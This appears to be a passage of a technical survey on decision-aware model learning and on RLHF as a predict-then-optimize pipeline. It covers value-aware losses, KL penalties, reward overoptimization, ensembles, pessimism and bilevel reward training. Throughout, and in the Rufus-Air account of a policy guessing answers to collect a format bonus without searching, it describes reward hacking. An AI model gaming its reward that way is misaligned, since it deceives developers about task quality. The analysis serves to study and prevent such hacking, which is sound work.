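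On cartpole, one model with a single hidden unit led to the maximum reward of 500, although it predicted an almost constant cart velocity and unrealistic cart positions. The models trained for planning had a higher squared error than a randomly initialized model. Likelihood-trained models of the same size predicted better but led to lower rewards. Nikishin and colleagues suggest that models trained for planning might transfer to new tasks in the same environment. The lift example shows the risk of relying on such transfer, since the environment stays the same and only the robot's options change.

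*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) more directly addresses the planner's tendency to exploit model errors. The method trains the model and the policy on one objective, a lower bound on the true expected reward. A classifier learns to tell real transitions from predicted ones, and the policy learns to avoid states where the predictions look unrealistic. The method was competitive with earlier ones and did better on some tasks where rewards are hard to find.

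### Why value-aware losses failed in practice

*Decision-Aware Model Learning for Actor-Critic Methods* (Lovatto, Bueno and colleagues, 2020) tested value-aware learning on continuous control tasks. Ordinary maximum likelihood often performed better, with less computation.

Later papers offer different explanations. In *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based*, Modhe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) blame outdated value estimates. They changed the objective and report better results than earlier value-aware methods on most of their control tasks.

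Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a model can reach a low loss by predicting an impossible state whose estimated value happens to be right. This can happen because the agent learns the value estimate only from states it has visited, so the estimate is unreliable elsewhere. In a pendulum task, a small neural network did this, and its loss grew rapidly after the value estimate changed, while a linear model remained stable.

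Their remedy, VaGraM, uses v only at next states that actually occurred. For each coordinate d of the state, it multiplies the squared prediction error by the squared slope of v:

loss = Σ_d (∂v/∂s_d)² · (ŝ_d − s′_d)²

If the value function's slope is nonzero in every state coordinate, only the observed next state gives zero loss. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, VaGraM did no better than maximum likelihood with the usual network of four layers and 200 units per layer. With two layers of 64 units, VaGraM earned almost as much reward as it had with the larger network, while the likelihood-trained model couldn't keep the robot upright. VaGraM also did much better with 15 irrelevant coordinates added to the state, but with 20, neither method worked reliably.

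In *λ-models*, Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) attribute many earlier failures to the model's design. They got IterVAML to work by having the model predict learned features of the next state instead of the state itself. They also added a loss for predicting those features accurately, so the successful method combined value-aware and ordinary prediction training. Across three simulated robots, value-aware losses clearly helped only on the hardest, a running humanoid, and did no harm on the other two.

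Random environments create another problem, which Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*. In practice, the loss often compares the value of one state sampled from the model with the value of one state that actually occurred. In the lift example with truck loading, the floors are worth 10 and 30. If the model predicts floor 2 with probability q, the average squared difference is

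(20q − 10)² + 400q(1 − q) + 100 = 200

The first term is the error in the average value, the second is the variance of the model's predictions, and the third is the variance of the real outcomes. Every q gives the same total, so the true model, with q = 0.5, has the same loss as one that always predicts floor 2. Voelcker and colleagues estimate the second term by sampling the model several times, then subtract it, which gives a corrected loss that is lowest at q = 0.5.

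This correction is enough for training the model, but MuZero also uses a similar loss to learn v. Even with a perfect model of a random environment, that loss can produce wrong values for individual states, because it compares a state sampled from the model with a different state that occurred in the environment. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend learning v separately. In the 2023 experiments, MuZero's advantage over a baseline without a value-aware loss disappeared when the humanoid's actions were very noisy.

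### Predicting what a code change will break

In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models as environment models for coding agents. They used the results of executed changes to train the models to predict which services a change would break, because a change to one program can pass its own tests and still break other services that depend on it. They measured accuracy with F1, which is twice the number of correctly predicted services divided by the sum of the sizes of the predicted and true sets.

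Two forecasts can have the same F1 but lead to different decisions. Suppose an agent must choose between change A, which breaks two services, and change B, which breaks four, and it picks the one predicted to break fewer. The first forecast lists four services for A, including the two that break, and two for B, both of which break. The second lists one service for A, which does break, and eight for B, including the four that break. Both forecasts have an F1 of 2/3 on each change, but the first leads the agent to choose B, which breaks two more services than A, while the second leads it to choose A.

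To test whether this matters in practice, Su and colleagues added random errors to the true sets of broken services. When the errors brought the ranking F1 down to 0.525, the average of nine learned models, choosing changes with the altered sets still led to lower regret than choosing with the learned models. Across the models and comparison methods, regret had a correlation of −0.56 with F1 and −0.93 with how often a method ranked pairs of changes correctly.

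A baseline that follows known dependencies between services had an F1 of 0.431 on a related set of predictions and a regret of 1.430 broken services. A much noisier oracle had an F1 of 0.213 but a slightly lower regret of 1.343. The learned models did much better than the baseline, with a regret of 0.593.

The comparison reversed when the agent had to decide which services to update before making a change. At an F1 of 0.546, plans based on the learned models scored higher than plans based on the perturbed oracle. This result is less certain because Su and colleagues had to interpolate between noise levels with F1 scores of 0.484 and 0.603. Ranking depends on the total number of services each change would break, while the update decision depends on each service's chance of breaking. The penalty is 0.25 for each service left broken and 0.05 for each update, so the agent should update any service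 with more than a 20% chance of breaking.

The models predict only one step ahead, so the study doesn't test how errors grow over a long plan. In one case, planning with a learned model was unnecessary. Plans based on the learned models scored 0.757, while testing every dependent service before deciding scored 0.826 when each test cost 0.01 and 0.780 when it cost 0.02.

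## Reward models and policies as a predict-then-optimize pipeline

We can compare reinforcement learning from human feedback to the delivery company's pipeline by treating the reward model as the predicted objective, policy optimization as the solver, and fitting the reward model to human comparisons as two-stage training. All three correspondences are roughly right, but the differences between the two pipelines determine which of the earlier results carry over. The aim is again to maximize rewards rather than minimize costs.

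### The reward model as the predicted objective

For a given prompt, the predicted rewards r̂ of all the responses a language model could give form a vector, like the predicted travel times ĉ. A policy gives each response y a probability π(y), so its average predicted reward is the sum of π(y)·r̂(y) over all responses, which is linear in r̂. Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes this sum always gives the response with the highest predicted reward, just as the routing program picks the route with the shortest predicted time. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) sets the problem up this way and treats it as decision-making with a misspecified objective.

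The list of possible responses is finite if responses have a maximum length, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already allows 10 billion responses of two tokens. Human comparisons cover almost none of the list, so nearly every predicted reward depends on how the reward model generalizes.

Nobody records the true reward either. Wang, Liu and Blanchet define it as the average reward that different users would give a response, but comparisons may not reveal that average. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators agree on only about 63% of the comparisons in a widely used Anthropic dataset. If six of ten users slightly prefer response A and the other four strongly prefer B, B can have the higher average reward, but A wins more comparisons and gets the higher predicted reward. Several surrogate losses led to the same mistake in the routing example, favoring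 the route that was slightly faster on most days but slower on average.

### Policy optimization as the solver

*Learning MDPs from Features* (Wang and Perrault, 2021), among others, also uses reinforcement learning as the solver in a predict-then-optimize pipeline. Policy optimization adjusts a neural network in small steps, using a sample of its responses, whereas a routing program finds the exact best route. The same network has to answer every prompt, so a change that improves its responses to one prompt can make its responses to another worse.

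*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) estimates the highest average reward possible at each KL divergence from the original model, using 10,000 sampled responses per prompt. It compares this limit with the results of PPO and GRPO, two common policy optimization algorithms, and best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. The two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and responding safely to harmful prompts. On both, best-of-N came close to the limit at every KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO achieved only a fraction of the possible gain, even after an extensive search for good settings. This shortfall isn't necessarily bad when the reward model has errors, because an optimizer that doesn't reach the highest predicted rewards may also avoid the worst overestimates.

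An inexact solver also means that a perfect ranking of the responses doesn't guarantee a good policy. Suppose a policy gives response 1 with probability p and response 2 otherwise. The slope of its average reward, with respect to the log-odds of response 1, is

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

A reward model that scores two responses 0.01 apart may rank them correctly, but training starts a hundred times more slowly than if it scored them 1 apart. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant may not help if the large differences are between responses that the policy almost never gives.

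Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. The training time needed for a given gain grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward's variance over the policy's responses. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore improve the true reward more slowly than a much less accurate one. In their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a learned reward sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward, which can't happen with an exact solver.

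### Fitting comparisons as two-stage training

Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response y beats y′ is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Reward-model training selects the model that makes the recorded comparisons most probable. This step doesn't involve the policy that will later use the rewards, so the procedure is two-stage training.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the fit nor the best policy. Similarly, a prediction error for a bridge that every route crosses doesn't change the choice of route.

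A two-stage travel-time model usually trains on records of the same roads that the solver will choose from. A reward model, however, often trains on comparisons of responses from an earlier or different model than the policy being optimized. As policy optimization changes which responses are common, the reward model has to score responses that were rare or absent in its training data.

### The policy that a KL penalty selects

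For one prompt, policy optimization with a KL penalty maximizes

Ĵ(π) = Σ π(y)·[r̂(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

To find the best policy, define

π̂(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r̂(y) = β·log(π̂(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

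Ĵ(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π̂)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so π̂ is the unique best policy.

The penalty therefore smooths the choice. Every response that the reference policy can give keeps some probability, whereas a linear solver switches abruptly from one route to another. Raising a response's predicted reward by β multiplies its probability relative to any other response by e, or about 2.7.

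The scale of the predictions also matters here. Doubling all the predicted travel times left the best route unchanged, but doubling all the predicted rewards has the same effect on the policy as halving β. A reward model can therefore rank every response correctly and still push the policy too far because its scores are too spread out.

### From reward errors to regret

Let r* be the true reward, e = r̂ − r* the error, and J(π) the objective Ĵ(π) with r* in place of r̂. Let π* be the policy that maximizes J. The KL-penalized regret, J(π*) − J(π̂), is how much worse the trained policy π̂ does than π* when both are scored by true reward minus the KL penalty.

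Since r̂ = r* + e, every policy satisfies Ĵ(π) = J(π) + E_π[e], where E_π is the average over the responses that π gives. It follows that

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + E_π̂[e] − E_π*[e]

The term in square brackets is never positive, because π̂ maximizes Ĵ. Dropping it gives

KL-penalized regret ≤ E_π̂[e] − E_π*[e]

The regret is at most the average overestimate under the trained policy minus the average overestimate under the optimal one. This has the same form as the linear-cost bound, which compares the errors on the chosen route and the best one. Both bounds follow from adding and subtracting the predicted objective. By the formula for Ĵ, the term dropped from the regret bound is exactly β·KL(π*‖π̂).

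Smoothing also allows a tighter bound when the errors are small. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) bounds the same regret using the square of the error. If no reward is wrong by more than ε, that bound is at most ε²/(2β). With ε = 0.1 and β = 1, this is 0.005, while the bound from the difference in average errors could be as high as 0.2. The square appears for the same reason as in the stock-ordering results, where a small move away from a smooth optimum raised the cost very little. Above ε = 4β, the squared bound is the weaker of the two.

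### A reward model that ranks 96% of pairs correctly

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | −5 | 6 |

The reward model scores the two common responses, A and B, exactly right, but it overrates the rare response C by 11. In a test on pairs of different responses sampled from the reference policy, about 96% of the pairs are A against B. The model ranks those correctly but gets every pair that includes C wrong.

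| Policy | Probability of C | Predicted reward | True reward | KL-penalized regret | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1% | 0.55 | 0.44 | – | – |
| β = 5 | 2.9% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| β = 2 | 13.3% | 1.33 | −0.13 | 1.18 | 1.46 |
| β = 1 | 68.8% | 4.35 | −3.21 | 6.40 | 7.56 |

At β = 1, the weight of C is 0.01 × e⁶, or about 4.03, compared with 0.5 for A and 0.49 × e, or about 1.33, for B. Dividing by the total gives C a probability of 4.03/5.87, or about 69%. The predicted reward rises as the true reward falls, so anyone who watched only the predicted reward would think training was going well. In the same accuracy test on responses from the policy trained at β = 1, the reward model ranks only about 8% of pairs correctly.

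No value of β makes this policy better than the reference. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a formula that explains why:

true reward gained = Cov(r*, exp(r̂/β)/Z)

where the covariance is over responses from the reference policy. When β is large, this is roughly Cov(r*, r̂)/β. In the example, Cov(r*, r̂) is −0.052. The ranking is nearly always right, but the error on C is large enough to make the covariance negative, so even slight optimization lowers the true reward.

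If C's reference probability were ten times lower, at 0.001, and B received the difference, the covariance would be positive. The true reward would then rise from 0.49 to about 0.55 at β = 2.5, before falling to −0.29 at β = 1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example, in which the reward model looks informative under the original policy but strong optimization favours a rare bad response.

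### How true reward changes during optimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimizing a policy against a learned reward model affects the true reward. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges so that they could calculate the true reward, and trained other reward models on its preferences. As they optimized policies against those models, the predicted reward kept rising. The gold reward first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, then levelled off or fell.

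They varied the amount of preference data but found no simple law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL divergence of at most K, trained on M comparisons, can then gain at most

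σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the probability that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The two limits have different causes. Moving a distance K from the reference policy is roughly like picking the best of e^K random responses. But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others, so beyond a certain point moving further can't help. The gain also grows very slowly with data. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only about 37%.

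Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected the best of up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest reward model with error-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But a curve based on log M explained almost as much, 99.0%, so the experiment shows that the gains slow sharply but doesn't settle the exact formula. They also used the gold reward to find each peak, which a developer with only human comparisons couldn't do. They left training policies for future work.

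The theory explains why the true reward stops rising, but not why it falls. In the constructions that come close to the limit, the predicted reward of each response is its average true reward given the comparisons. Such a reward model has no optimistic bias, for the same reason that Smith and Winkler's Bayesian estimates have none when the prior is correct. Real reward models lack this guarantee, so optimizing further against them can reduce the true reward.

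Wang, Liu and Blanchet observed such a fall in actual policy training. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model against one reward model and evaluated it with a larger, held-out one. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of pairs. With PPO, the held-out reward peaked at 1.20 above its starting value, when the training reward had risen by 2.35. Both scores come from learned models, so this comparison would not reveal errors that the two share.

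Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. According to the survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues, DPO and related methods still get worse in a similar way when the policy moves far from the reference policy.

### A laboratory's experience

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's researchers dealt with these risks in a 106-billion-parameter model. They trained it in eight stages and used the learned reward last, after stages with more reliable rewards such as checked mathematics answers and code tests. This order limits the time the policy has to exploit the least reliable reward.

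Performance still fell in some of their trial runs. Training on one unfiltered set of prompts noticeably worsened coding and instruction following. A more varied set was hard for the reward model to score reliably. Scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse during that training, even as the reward slowly rose. These losses may not all come from errors in the reward model, since training on a narrow set of tasks can also weaken other skills.

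For the final run, they filtered the first set of prompts, penalized long responses and stopped after 29 iterations. The model's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on a benchmark of hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the other benchmarks they monitored during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points. A learned reward with known flaws can still be useful when developers restrict the prompts, limit the training and check the results by other means.

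The team also saw reward hacking without a learned reward model. While training the model to search the web, they gave a bonus for putting the final answer in the required format, and the policy learned to earn the bonus by guessing without searching. They removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls for a positive reward.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict a good policy?

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response among four, so guessing would score 25%. A separate set of questions has several correct answers each, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There the benchmark tests whether the reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring one correct answer over another.

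Accuracy on the benchmark correlated strongly with best-of-N sampling results. It was also a useful signal for PPO, but the highest-scoring reward model was not always the best choice, because the trained policy could be much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

This difference makes sense because best-of-N only ranks responses from a fixed model, which is close to what the benchmark tests. PPO changes the responses during training, and the three-response example shows how quickly accuracy can then fall. Razin and colleagues' result suggests another cause. A reward model may clearly separate the likely responses of one policy but give nearly equal scores to those of another, so PPO would improve the second policy slowly even if the reward model ranked its responses perfectly.

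A reward model's accuracy in a particular area can be more informative than its average accuracy. The reward model Amazon's team used scores 78.4 overall on RewardBench 2, but only 50.0 on following precise instructions. The team likewise found that the model couldn't reliably judge whether responses met complex constraints, and left such prompts out of the stage that used it.

### What a KL penalty can and can't do

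*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye et al., 2024) gives the example of a policy that fills its responses with bold text or emoji because the learned reward model gives them higher scores. A KL penalty discourages this if the reference policy rarely writes that way. But the penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, not on whether the change is an improvement. In the three-response example, raising β from 1 to 5 limits the damage from C but also slows the shift from A to B. With a perfect reward model, the same increase in β would lower the true reward from 0.73 to 0.53.

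Zhao and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can reduce the amount of feedback needed. The number of samples required to bring the KL-penalized regret below a small ε grows in proportion to 1/ε, whereas earlier analyses needed 1/ε². As in the squared-error bound, the regret depends on the square of the reward error, so if the error shrinks like 1/√n with n samples, the regret shrinks like 1/n. The proof assumes that the reward family contains the true reward and that the reference policy covers the possible responses well.

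Coverage can be measured by comparing the squared error on any one response with the average squared error under the reference policy. In the example, the squared error on C is 121, and the average is 0.01 × 121 = 1.21. The error on C is 100 times the average, so a test on typical responses can badly understate the error on a rare one.

How far a KL limit protects the policy also depends on how often very large errors occur. For any λ > 0, Wang, Liu and Blanchet use the inequality

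E_π[|e|] ≤ (KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(λ|e|)]) / λ

where E_ref is the average over the reference policy's responses. If large errors are rare enough, the second term is finite, and limiting the KL divergence limits the average error. If the errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large ones are not rare enough, the second term is infinite and the inequality gives no protection.

Suppose a reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t². Errors above 10,000 then occur in one response out of 100 million. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time raises its average predicted reward by at least 100, but its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.13. If the probability were e^(−t), equally rare errors would start at about 18, and the same shift would add only about 0.2. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are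 heavy-tailed, as in the first case, some policies can achieve arbitrarily high predicted reward while being no more useful than the original model, even with a KL penalty. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

### Averaging several reward models

Averaging the scores of several reward models helps if their errors are independent. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as the number of reward models n grows, the resulting policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the true reward, at a rate of 1/√n. Their proof assumes that, for each response, the errors average to zero across possible reward models. If ten reward models all overrate C by 11, their average also overrates C by 11.

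Reward models often share errors because developers build them from the same pretrained model or fit them to the same data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which ensembles of reward models with separately pretrained base models worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members made some of the same mistakes.

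Wang, Liu and Blanchet compared several protections, with five training runs for each method. None of the methods in the table had an explicit KL penalty. The table gives the highest held-out reward reached during training, relative to the starting policy, and the training reward at the same point.

| Method | Peak held-out reward | Training reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
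| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 |

Both ways of combining reward models reached a lower peak true reward than plain PPO. Earlier experiments found that averaging reduced reward hacking, so its value seems to depend on the set-up. The peak also measures only one kind of protection against reward hacking. A developer who can't see the true reward won't know when to stop training, and might prefer a method with a lower peak if its true reward then fell more slowly.

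### Pessimistic rewards

A pessimistic method lowers the predicted rewards of responses about which the reward model is uncertain. The correction doesn't have to be exact to help. In the three-response example, subtracting 5 from C's predicted reward still leaves it 6 too high, but the policy's true reward at β = 1 rises from −3.21 to 0.64. Subtracting 5 from all three predicted rewards would leave the policy unchanged. Pessimism therefore helps only if the uncertainty estimates indicate which responses are likely to be overrated, and disagreement between reward models can't reveal an error they all share.

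The worst-case reward method in the table did worst because it penalizes concentrating probability on a good response as heavily as on a bad one. It assumes that the reward of any response could be wrong by up to a fixed amount, so it avoids giving a high probability to any single response.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet's own method instead minimizes the worst-case regret, which is the most a policy could fall short of the best policy under any plausible set of rewards. In practice, it adds a bonus for responses that the policy rarely gives but that have a high predicted reward. They prove that this does at least as well as the worst-case reward method when the reward model ranks all responses correctly. But in the three-response example, where C has the highest predicted reward, the method would put all the probability on C even if it allowed for errors of up to 5. Its lead in the table may also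 be partly due to tuning, since they used a stronger reward model to set the size of the possible error and to choose other settings.

Several newer methods estimate uncertainty for each response. Wang, He and colleagues' diffusion reward model generates many rewards for the same response to show how widely reasonable judgements might differ. A developer can then use a low estimate from that range instead of the average. They report that this cautious scoring improved the reward model's choices, and that using the model in policy training led to better policies. However, a range that reflects disagreement between people can miss errors in the reward model, which could give consistently high rewards to a response that everyone would dislike.

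Pessimism can also help best-of-N sampling, which tends to pick more overrated responses as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that a pessimistic score improves the selection, but only in a simplified setting that the paper doesn't present as a realistic model of language or rewards.

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, protect against a different kind of change, one in the prompts that users send. They train the reward model on the worst reweighting of its comparisons within a set distance of the original data, then optimize the policy on the worst reweighting of the prompts in the same way. With models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, this improved both the policies and the reward model's average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, especially for reasoning. Reweighting can't cover a kind of response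 that never appears in the data, a limit it shares with reweighting in the demand forecasts for the language model service.

Conservative training at one stage may cause problems at the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping reasoning models closer to a reference during initial training on a fixed dataset led to more reward hacking in later training, when the policy reached responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Developers sometimes train conservatively at first because they expect it to make later training on the policy's own responses safer.

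## Training a reward model on the policy it produces

Developers can apply decision-focused learning to a reward model by choosing its parameters φ so that a policy optimized for its predicted rewards r̂ scores well on a separate measure, such as human ratings of the policy's responses. This is bilevel optimization, in which the inner problem is to optimize the policy for r̂ and the outer problem is to choose φ.

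### The gradient of true reward

Suppose the outer measure is the true reward r*, and policy optimization finds the exact KL-penalized policy π̂(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β)/Z. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to φ gives

∇log π̂(y) = (1/β)·(∇r̂(y) − E_π̂[∇r̂])

A change in φ therefore makes a response more likely if it raises that response's score by more than the average. The average true reward is the sum of π̂(y)·r*(y), and the gradient of π̂(y) is π̂(y)·∇log π̂(y), so

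∇E_π̂[r*] = (1/β)·Cov(r*, ∇r̂)

where the covariance is over the policy's own responses. For the score of a single response y, this equals π̂(y)·(r*(y) − E_π̂[r*])/β. Training raises the scores of responses that are better than the policy's average and lowers the rest.

In the earlier three-response example, the reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of 6, when its true reward is −5.

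| β | Probability of C | True reward | Gradient on C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9% | 0.38 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 68.8% | −3.21 | −1.23 |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | −4.99 | −0.03 |

At β = 1, the gradient is 0.688 × (−5 + 3.21) = −1.23, so lowering C's score by 0.1 raises the true reward by about 0.12. At β = 5, the policy rarely gives C, so lowering C's score raises the true reward less. The gradient is just as small at β = 0.5, because the policy almost always gives C, which makes C hardly worse than the policy's average response. A developer who optimizes the policy too strongly before correcting the reward model can therefore lose the signal needed to correct it.

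As training lowers C's score, C becomes rare and the gradient shrinks. At β = 1, lowering the score from 6 to 0 raises the true reward from −3.21 to 0.70, and the gradient shrinks to −0.03. Lowering the score further, to the correct value of −5, adds only another 0.03 to the true reward, so the policy gains little from a correct score once the score is low enough.

The same gradient also changes scores that are already correct. At β = 1, the gradient for B's score is 0.96 because B is much better than the policy's average. Even when C is gone, raising B's score above 1 moves more probability from A to B, so the reward model gradually cancels the KL penalty. A developer who wants to keep the penalty must include it in the outer measure. The gradient then becomes (1/β)·Cov(r* − r̂, ∇r̂), which is zero when all the scores are correct up to a shared constant.

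A reward model usually can't change one score at a time. Suppose one parameter raises the scores of B and C equally, perhaps because both responses are long. The gradients for the two scores sum to −0.27 at β = 1 and +0.03 at β = 5, so training lowers the parameter at β = 1 and raises it at β = 5. The best setting for a reward model with this limitation therefore depends on how strongly the developer will optimize against it.

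### Computing the gradient in practice

The covariance formula assumes that training finds the exact KL-penalized policy, but a real language model only approximates it. Other methods estimate how the reward parameters affect the policy.

One option is implicit differentiation, which Nikishin and colleagues used to train environment models. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, give the gradient of an outer loss f as

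∇_φ f − ∇²_φπ J · (∇²_ππ J)⁻¹ · ∇_π f

where J is the inner objective. The matrix to invert has a row and a column for every policy parameter, so for a model with 9 billion parameters it would have about 81 quintillion entries. Approximations can avoid writing it out, but estimating second derivatives from sampled responses is still very expensive.

Unrolling treats a fixed number of policy updates as one long calculation and differentiates through all of them. It needs no inverse, but the calculation grows with the number of updates. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) also points out that unrolling ties the derivative to one particular training procedure.

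Penalty methods need only first derivatives. They train one policy, π₁, to maximize the inner objective and another, π₂, to maximize the inner objective minus w times the outer loss. The gradient of the outer loss is then approximately

∇_φ f + (1/w)·(E_π₁[∇r̂] − E_π₂[∇r̂])

In the three-response example at β = 1, let the outer loss be the negative of the true reward. With w = 0.1, C has a probability of 68.8% under π₁ and 55.4% under π₂. Dividing the change from π₁ to π₂ by 0.1 gives an estimate of −1.34 for the gradient of the true reward with respect to C's score, compared with the exact −1.23. With w = 0.01, the estimate improves to −1.24, but dividing by a smaller number magnifies the sampling noise. With 1,000 responses from each policy, the standard error is about 0.2 at w = 0.1. At w = 0.01 it is about 2.1, which is larger than the magnitude of the gradient.

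Zeng and colleagues gradually shrink w and update the reward and both policies in a single loop, instead of retraining the policies after every change to the reward. Let ε be the target for the squared length of the gradient. They prove that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to ε⁻³ if the inner problem includes a fixed bonus for keeping the policy random, and to ε⁻¹⁰ if the aim is to solve the problem without the bonus. Halving ε therefore takes 8 times as many samples in the first case and about 1,000 times as many in the second.

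*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) reduces the requirement to ε⁻² by using the formula for the exact regularized policy. For tasks with many steps, it replaces ∇r̂ in the covariance with the discounted sum of reward gradients that follows each action. If the policy family can't represent the exact policy, the result is approximate.

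Saxena and Aggarwal avoid differentiating through the inner training by replacing each reward with one of two fixed values, chosen at random so that the expected value equals the original reward. The reward parameters then affect training only through known probabilities, which are easy to differentiate. This gives an unbiased gradient for the policy that training returns, even if that policy isn't optimal. But the number of samples needed grows as ε⁻⁸ when ε is the target error for both levels, so halving ε takes 256 times as many samples.

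These guarantees are for reaching a point with a small gradient. The three-response policy at β = 0.5 also has a small gradient, even though it gives the worst response 99.7% of the time.

### Using comparisons as the outer measure

Since nobody observes r*, bilevel methods for human feedback often use another outer loss, which measures how badly the reward model predicts people's preferences between pairs of responses sampled from the policy. The gradient of this loss has a direct part, which improves the reward model's predictions on the policy's current responses, and an indirect part, which changes the policy so that it produces pairs for which preferences are easier to predict.

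A worse policy can have a lower outer loss if its responses are easier to compare. Suppose response C is far worse than response B. If a policy always gives B, both responses in every pair are identical, so the best possible prediction is 50% and the log loss is 0.69. If a policy gives B and C equally often, half of its pairs compare B with C. A correct reward model predicts those almost perfectly, so the average loss falls to about 0.36. This may not happen in practice, because the reward model's scores would also have to produce that mixture of responses, but the loss alone doesn't prevent it.

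*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that the two levels reduce to one when the KL-penalized policy is exact. The reward r̂(y) equals β·log(π̂(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant that cancels in comparisons, so the policy's probabilities can serve as the reward model. Training then resembles direct preference optimization on fresh responses, with an extra term because changing the policy also changes which pairs it produces.

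Experiments with full bilevel training are still small. Zeng and colleagues trained networks with four transformer layers to write positive tweets, using a rule-based sentiment score in place of human judges. Their method produced more positive tweets than standard training or a method that alternated reward and policy updates without the indirect part. It also did better than alternating updates on a 10-by-10 grid, where the outer problem places a goal and the inner agent walks to it. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an earlier bilevel method outperformed PEBBLE, a method for learning rewards from preferences.

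Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, use a different outer measure, the probability that the trained model assigns to real data. They work out the best reward exactly for a case in which the data follow a normal distribution with variance σ². The reward is −u(ŷ − y)², where ŷ is the model's output and y the real value, and the inner problem adds λ times the entropy, a measure of the output's randomness. The best penalty is

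u = λ/(2σ²)

The best penalty is milder when the data are noisier. For the same data, doubling λ doubles the best penalty, because the reward has to offset a stronger push towards randomness. On synthetic data, a model trained with this reward matched ordinary maximum likelihood and learned the mean and variance faster. The other tests covered tabular classification and model-based reinforcement learning, but not language models.

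### Refitting on the policy's own responses

A method that needs less compute keeps the direct part of the gradient and drops the indirect part. Developers sample responses from the current policy, collect new labels, refit the reward model and optimize the policy again. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) calls this online training and contrasts it with offline training, which collects labels once.

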